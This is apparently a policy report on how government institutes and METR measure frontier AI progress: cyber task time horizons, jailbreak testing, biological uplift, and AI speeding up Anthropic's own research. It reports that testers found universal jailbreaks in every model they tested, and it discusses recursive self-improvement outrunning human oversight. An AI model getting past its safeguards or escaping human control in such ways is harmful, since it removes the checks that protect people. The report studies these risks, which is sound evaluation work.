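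The safeguards result is the weakest evidence of a trend, because it compares only two models. The department's press release presented it as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. AISI's specialists broke the first model with a publicly known method and had to invent a new one for the second, so at least part of the difference came from fixing a known vulnerability. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

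A study of people without scientific training comes closer to measuring danger. Participants wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean that about 54 per cent of the model group had. People who can write a feasible protocol may not be able to carry it out, but AISI says that its internal studies have also found novices succeeding at hard laboratory work with a model's help.

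AISI expects its results to understate what models can do. When its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and an attacker might spend longer than that.

The figures are also hard for outsiders to check. AISI doesn't disclose the details of high-risk tasks, and it designed the report to show general trends without comparing developers. ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's doubling time from METR's published runs, but nobody outside AISI can do the same from a chart of averages. Outside researchers can see only the conclusions of what the UK government calls a shared evidence base.

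### The cyber time horizon

AISI's best-known series measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. The fullest account is AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. In each task a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Some tasks test reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and others involve breaking into websites. AISI measured task length by timing human experts on just over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated time horizons much as METR does, but emphasised the 80 per cent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes.

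AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit also keeps old and new models comparable. But in larger simulations, where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, it finds that recent models gain the most from a bigger allowance. So the limit probably lowers the newest models' results more than those of older models, which would make progress look slower than it is.

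In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which it published in the trends report as an upper bound, meaning that progress might be faster. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of 2.8-fold.

New models are only one possible reason for the change. The chart in the trends report goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up then, the trend from 2023 would look slower because it includes the earlier period. The figures for how long tasks take people also differ, since the earlier chart used only experts' estimates. The choice of success rate can't explain the change, because the November estimate was eight months at both 50 and 80 per cent. AISI could settle much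 of this by recalculating the November estimate with the later starting date.

AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the trend by leaving out each in turn. This gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or annual growth between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any single model. The check can't reveal a fault in the tasks, because every model was tested on the same ones.

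Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Counting from the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, a model on that path would have reached eight hours around August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 was completing five of them every time. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but no plausible adjustment for that would explain the 15-month difference.

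AISI could not measure how far the two models had moved beyond the trend, because even the longest task in its suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, was not hard enough to find their limits. It also had few human timings for the six longest tasks. AISI said the two models might represent an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not revise its headline figure to include them. That seems right, because the test had largely stopped distinguishing the best models from one another.

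AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had tested an earlier version shortly before, so a capability can appear between two versions of what the public regards as one model. Neither range had defenders, and the attacker began with access to the network. AISI promised tougher ranges with active defences, but its later range, Zero Energy, still had no human defenders.

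### What the agreement with METR confirms

AISI cites METR's data in support of its own estimate that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. Using the data for models from late 2024 onwards, AISI calculated that the 80 per cent time horizon for software tasks doubles at a similar rate, every 4.2 months, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included.

The two organisations have different staff, tasks and human testers, so the rapid doubling is unlikely to come from a scoring fault at one of them or from a few slow testers. This matters because each series depends on a small number of long tasks, where one fault could have a large effect.

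The agreement is much weaker evidence that AI is becoming dangerous at that rate. AISI's trends report credits METR with the method, so the two series share its weaknesses. Both organisations test many of the same models on tasks that a program can check, so if such tasks exaggerate progress, both series will exaggerate it. Cyber work also overlaps with programming, so a model that improves at one will usually improve at the other.

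The closeness of the two numbers also depends on AISI's decision to recalculate METR's figure with AISI's own starting date and success rate. AISI had a good reason to do this, because the estimates would not otherwise have been comparable. But METR's own headline estimate in January, for models since 2024 at 50 per cent success, was 89 days, or just under three months, which is substantially shorter than AISI's 4.7 months.

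A count of real attacks would be more independent. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. This count may be skewed because organisations probably report more when attacks are in the news, and November included a highly publicised one on the Department for Work and Pensions.

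### From cyber tasks to "capabilities"

As the figure spread, people stopped mentioning its caveats. Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in April 2026 that the doubling time was four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, which would normally round to five. Doubling every four months gives eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold at 4.7 months. AISI may have given ministers a newer estimate, since it had tested Mythos Preview by then. AISI published its detailed account of the estimate, with all the caveats about tokens and long tasks, in May.

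techUK, the trade association for the technology industry, went further in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, telling members that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". This omits the word "cyber", the success rate and the token limit, leaving a claim that AISI never made. Little harm followed, because the advice was to have boards take cyber security seriously and to use a basic certification scheme, which a business should do whether the doubling time is four months or eight.

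### What the directors' letter rests on

ITPro reported that Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November was based on AISI's cyber doubling times, but the letter behind the warning seems to have a different basis. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by AISI's two directors, discusses AI systems that help to build their successors. The statistics in Inc. Russia's summary of the letter come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the summary doesn't mention the cyber series. The Straits Times quotes the directors in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

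| Claim in the letter, as reported | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own figures |
| An average OpenAI researcher directs AI work each day equal to nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI's own figures |
| AI building its successors without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Judgment, drawing on such figures |
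| No reliable evidence exists that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | Judgment about the state of research |
| Automated research could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027 | Judgment, with stated uncertainty |
| AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them | Judgment, "highly uncertain" |

The last claim, which Burnham read out, is that capabilities are outrunning control. The company figures cannot establish this, because they measure only how much research work AI does and no agreed measure of control exists. The directors had to judge control from what they knew about safety techniques. Even the figures on research work have gaps. AISI's primer, published the same day, notes that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so AI can do a large share of the work without making a large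 share of the decisions.

According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that much of the data consisted of developers' internal estimates. They also listed things that could slow progress: shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Evidence like that can justify a warning, because waiting for proof also carries risks. But it would be a mistake to cite the letter as if AISI had measured progress toward recursive self-improvement.

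It is also unclear how much the letter changed. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the commentator Tom Ough thought it took both the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The two came within about a week of each other. Burnham then created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget had already assigned £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier models, as well as cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils.

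### The Manchester Compact and the promised standards

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Under his principle of openness about risks, developers would also have to report incidents quickly. He acknowledged to MPs that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

AISI is meant to supply the technical part sooner. Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes them as draft voluntary industry standards for monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research and risk management. A standard for what companies should monitor and disclose would probably last longer than a numerical limit. At AISI's February rate, the cyber time horizon would grow almost sixfold between the directors' letter and the Manchester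 summit, so a limit that looked demanding in the first draft could be obsolete by the final one.

Transparency standards would also address the letter's main weakness. If Anthropic and OpenAI counted automated research the same way and let someone check their counts, AISI could base its next warning on comparable figures. It is unclear whether they would do this without a legal duty.

### No legal right to a model

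AISI has never had a right to test anyone's model. Kyle said in Munich that its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. These partnerships do give it access to models. Responding to the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a government spokesperson told LBC that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

AISI fits its trend to the most capable models of each period. If a company withholds the strongest one, or uses it in-house for months before anyone else sees it, the curve ends at a weaker model and progress looks slower. AISI's published trend is therefore more likely to lag behind the real frontier than to run ahead of it, regardless of any errors in the tasks.

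The government by convention replies to select committee reports within two months. Its reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's finding that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation should come around January 2027.

Before it took office, Labour committed in its manifesto to binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList essay that quotes this commitment, complained that the government had introduced no such bill more than a year later and proposed AISI as the regulator. The bill that Downing Street promoted on 30 November 2026 would toughen cyber security rules for essential services and data centres, while Burnham asked AI developers for transparency and responsibility.

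One argument for leaving AISI without powers is that companies might share less with a body that could fine them for what it found. Companies let AISI's staff attack their safeguards and use the findings to repair them. The argument is strongest while every leading company cooperates. Once one of them holds back a model, AISI can offer only more cooperation. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested to ITPro that Britain could make transparency a condition of operating in the country. This would give ministers some leverage over companies that want British customers, though a company might launch its newest model elsewhere first.

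### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press article carried by WSOC-TV. The article uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI has used its tests to compare countries as well as models. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and concluded that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost and security. CAISI avoided the usual problem of getting access, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. But the result had a legitimacy problem, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, presented it as proof that American AI dominates.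 His claim doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it gave a government in Beijing or Brussels an obvious reason to want its own.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This supports the general claim that Chinese models trail the leaders, and it comes from a government with less at stake in the US-China rivalry. It doesn't amount to British acceptance of CAISI's figures, because AISI ran its own tests, measured only cyber skills, and compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

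A lag measured in months is also easy to misread, because the Chinese models could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in task length grows. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the Chinese models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long.

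## Company figures on AI doing AI research, and an audit with the evidence removed

The firmest numbers in the November letter from the AI Security Institute's directors came from Anthropic and OpenAI. They concern the share of AI development work that AI systems already do. This matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and may speed it up again. A safety team that expects to have two years before a certain kind of model arrives might then have only one.

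Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon by running it on a set of tasks. To measure the speed of research, they need records that only the developer has, such as what staff used each model for, how much computing power went into training and how many people worked on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the pace of research because most of it happens inside AI companies.

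Outsiders may not know about the strongest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR described them in November. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

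### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known series, given in the directors' letter, is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It had reached 26 per cent by August 2026. People still supervise this work. Anthropic uses its own models to judge which work Claude led, which is understandable because human raters would probably struggle to get through so much material. But a model's errors may follow a pattern. If the model gave Claude too much credit every month, the reported share would be too high, and if Anthropic changed the model between two months, that change alone could make the share rise.

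OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates by length of task. In October 2026, for example, their success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours was 46 per cent. When OpenAI first published such measurements, on 6 September, it argued that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading laboratories, and it hoped to make disclosing this data a norm. Google has also published success rates for some of its internal work, and Naam used them in his criticism of METR's chart.

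AI's share of a company's research can rise while its success rate falls. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks of about three hours each, and its staff give 40 of them to AI agents, which complete 18. The success rate, the kind of figure OpenAI reports, is 45 per cent, and the AI's share of the research, the kind Anthropic reports, is 18 per cent. Six months later the models are better, so staff give them 80 of 100 tasks, including harder ones, and the agents complete 32. The success rate has fallen to 40 per cent and the share has risen to 32 per cent. An official therefore couldn't tell which company was further ahead by comparing OpenAI's 46 per cent with Anthropic's 26 per cent.

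### From code and staff polls to research speed

Neither series shows how much faster the research goes. Anthropic also counts code, which seems closer to output. In June 2026 it reported that its typical engineer had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

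Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, estimated what the eightfold rise implied for a researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before 2025, and in every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled that output.

A simple illustration, not one of Kwa's own models, shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that code and everything else a researcher does matter equally, so that output is the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of today's code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output doubles. If three-quarters is padding, output rises by a factor of only about 1.4. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and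 that Claude checked the maths but no other person did.

Anthropic's staff give much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October 2026, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji reactions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had already criticized an earlier survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain. Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the question and how long people had spent answering it. It added that Anthropic could reasonably leave such results out of future documents if it didn't think the survey meant much.

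The staff could be right about their own work even if the company as a whole sped up far less. Suppose the work that AI helps with used to take 55 per cent of the time needed to produce a better model, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. Making the AI-assisted work 12 times faster cuts the total time to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of what it was, so the company produces better models about twice as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the company would produce them only 2.2 times as fast.

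### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because of these problems, Anthropic and METR also measure the pace of research by the models it produces. They use a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models go from failing nearly all of it to solving nearly all of it.

Epoch's method estimates three quantities together from a large table of results: the ability of each model, C; the difficulty of each benchmark, D; and the steepness, a, with which scores on that benchmark rise as ability rises. The expected score is

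score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to task lengths. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Old and new models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as models in between link their benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

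The curve also shows why saturation is a problem. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 150 scores 50 per cent and a model at 160 scores 73 per cent, so the test separates them easily. Models at 180 and 190 are also ten points apart in capability, but they score 95 and 98 per cent, so a few faulty questions could hide the difference or suggest one where none exists.

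Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a straight line to its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, a later release, was only one point above the line. Because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier, it didn't directly affect Anthropic's calculation of the change in slope. This rule is sensible for tracking the best available model, but it means a disappointing release does not pull the trend down.

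Dividing the recent slope by the earlier one gives the speed-up. A ratio of two means that models now gain in one year as many points as they used to gain in two. As with METR's minutes, nobody can independently confirm that a point represents as much ability at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI tested four measures of progress and found strong evidence in three, including its own index, that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line since 2023. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. That acceleration could have come from a new way of training models, whether or not AI did any of the research.

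### A factor of two in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The company's risk reports assess how close it is to that threshold, and no outside body decides whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR has reviewed the relevant part of two of these reports and both times disagreed with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

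The February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

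METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field since its release. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes the expected changes into account. An official who accepted Anthropic's conclusion in February would have been right, according to METR, but Anthropic's published argument would not have been a good reason to accept it.

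By August the question was whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. Anthropic said in its next public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

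METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate was so close to two that the choice of wording largely determined whether the public heard that Anthropic had reached the threshold, though neither wording was false.

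### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on the study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything would stop the speed-up from going further.

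METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic also provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, data on how efficiently its training methods used that compute, surveys, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers met the team often and helped collect and analyze the data. Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

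The team worked from these records and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic for both the scores and the explanation of what they meant. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that subject.

As usual, METR took no payment, and it used most of the free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed a more general pressure, which is that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

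### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The team writes that diminishing returns would make a clear speed-up surprising, in a passage translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A company would normally need much more of other resources, such as computing power or researchers, just to keep finding improvements at the old rate.

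The main published evidence is the slope of the AECI, where the result depends heavily on the method.

| Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main calculation, with newer unreleased models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's calculations with other analytical choices |
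| 1.4 | METR's calculation with models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added data on models that Anthropic had not yet released. These models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

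The confidence interval understates how uncertain the estimate is. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

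METR offers two explanations for the lower result with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first would be a serious problem for the headline ratio of 1.9, which would fall to about 1.5 if Anthropic's true rate of progress before October 2025 was a quarter higher than the rate calculated from its scores. If the second explanation is right, the higher figure could still be correct.

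The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. On balance, the public evidence is stronger for the claim that Anthropic sped up than for the claim that it sped up by a factor of two. Even the METR team, which had seen more evidence than the public has, would not rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3.

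Some accounts obscured these distinctions. Chan and Huamani open their news report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mention well-specified tasks further down. thezvi calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although METR offered it as a judgement.

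### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if a company works at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 gain. Without AI, the company would work at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The guess rests partly on ruling out another explanation. More compute is the usual reason that models improve, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. However, it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed.

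The interviews offer a plausible mechanism. One researcher said that programming a single idea could take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. In this case AI was helping people. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though staff described "signs of life" suggesting that they could soon. The study is therefore weak evidence that recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense of AI building its successors without people, has begun. It is stronger evidence that research can speed up substantially before then, and METR had complained that the February risk report left this out.

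METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. This is the most useful finding for forecasting the next year, but Anthropic removed the details behind it from the public version.

### The case for the redactions and against them

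METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary in the public version.

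METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It reported that they did, and wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers can examine the published estimates from the AECI, but not most of the evidence that led the team to settle on about two within a range from 1.1 to 2.9, or to attribute most of the change to AI.

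McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off and would publish its own analysis within weeks.

His argument is strong for training methods, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for forecasts of a future model's scores, since knowing a score does not help anyone reach it. Such forecasts would also have interested investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. If he is right, the details become more valuable to competitors as AI speeds up research, which strengthens the case for hiding them just when the public most needs to know them.

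The Indian Express reports that some commentators went further and called Anthropic's position contradictory, because a company that campaigns for AI safety was helping to speed up AI. Publishing the full report would not have answered that criticism, because it concerns what Anthropic does. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no study at all. He wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

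Anthropic had agreed to narrower redaction rights for other work before the study came out. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under the arrangement announced on 15 October, METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. These categories do not appear to cover a forecast or an estimate of how much AI has sped up research. McCandlish says the acceleration study was separate from the embedded-evaluator scheme and began well before it.

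### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing pages

A public body can check the evidence in confidence, without competitors seeing it. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, to ask for the full report by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

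Byrne also asked for the basis of each redaction. The committee would accept access to the missing material in some other form, which could allow a confidential reading. Commons committees can formally call for papers, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a company whose records are mostly abroad. Byrne's letter therefore mainly tests what Anthropic will do voluntarily when elected politicians ask.

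The committee had already had to take a company's word on 13 October, when it questioned executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the MPs that his company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It may well be, but the MPs had no test results of their own to compare with his account.

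If Anthropic lets the committee read the report, the public will depend on the MPs' judgement as well as METR's. That would still be an improvement, since the MPs don't need Anthropic's consent for their next inquiry. They would probably need technical help to interpret the evidence, because even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

The meaning of a figure can also change on its way to politicians. METR gave the range from 1.3 to 3 as the uncertainty about the speed-up that had already happened, but Faisal's account of the letter describes it as the amount by which the pace could accelerate further. An MP who relied on Faisal's account would think METR had forecast a second acceleration of up to threefold.

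### What the law makes developers disclose

METR's guide for laboratory staff covers four sets of rules on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. The rules deal mainly with how companies assess and manage serious risks. The three best-known sets do not require companies to publish a standard measure of how much AI has sped up their research.

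SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. That duty can apply to a model the company never releases, the kind that mattered most in METR's study. But a developer could comply without calculating a speed-up, and these internal-use summaries go to the state, not to the public.

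The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise requires safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including the risk assessment. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are mandatory. An AI Office official might learn a good deal about research automation from such a report, but could compare companies' figures only if the companies happened to count in the same way.

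OpenAI called in September 2026 for mandatory national rules on AI safety. A rule requiring companies to report on research automation would have to define a task, specify when AI has led or completed it, and decide who rates this. Otherwise Anthropic could report a share, OpenAI could report a success rate, and both would comply. The rule would also have to cover models in internal use, or the statistics would omit the models that do most of the research.

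A legal duty would not remove the problem of redactions either, since SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets from the documents they must publish. But the company must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. METR's study was voluntary, so Byrne had to write a letter asking for an explanation of each redaction.

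## The network of government institutes and the metrology precedent

In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes put the same questions to Llama-3.1 405B, an AI model Meta had released for anyone to download, and got different scores. All three ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

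| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

An F1 score penalises an answer both for including wrong material and for leaving out right material.

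The gap on the maths test was largely an accident. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams gave the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different token limits and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they had fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

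On the reading test, the American team's score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. Debugging could not close this gap because nobody had made a mistake. The teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the wording mattered, and the American team had spent extra time improving its own. The stated uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4 points cover only chance variation in the selection of questions, and leave out the choice of prompt, which had a far larger effect. An official who compared one model's American score with another model's British score could mistake a nine-point difference caused by the prompts for a difference in ability.

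### Ten members, without China

The institutes ran this pilot for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco in November 2024. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not on the list, although the network planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

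China is not in the network either, and its absence matters more because Chinese companies develop some of the strongest open models. When CAISI or AISI measures how far those models trail the leading ones, it uses methods China had no part in choosing, which probably makes the results less legitimate there.

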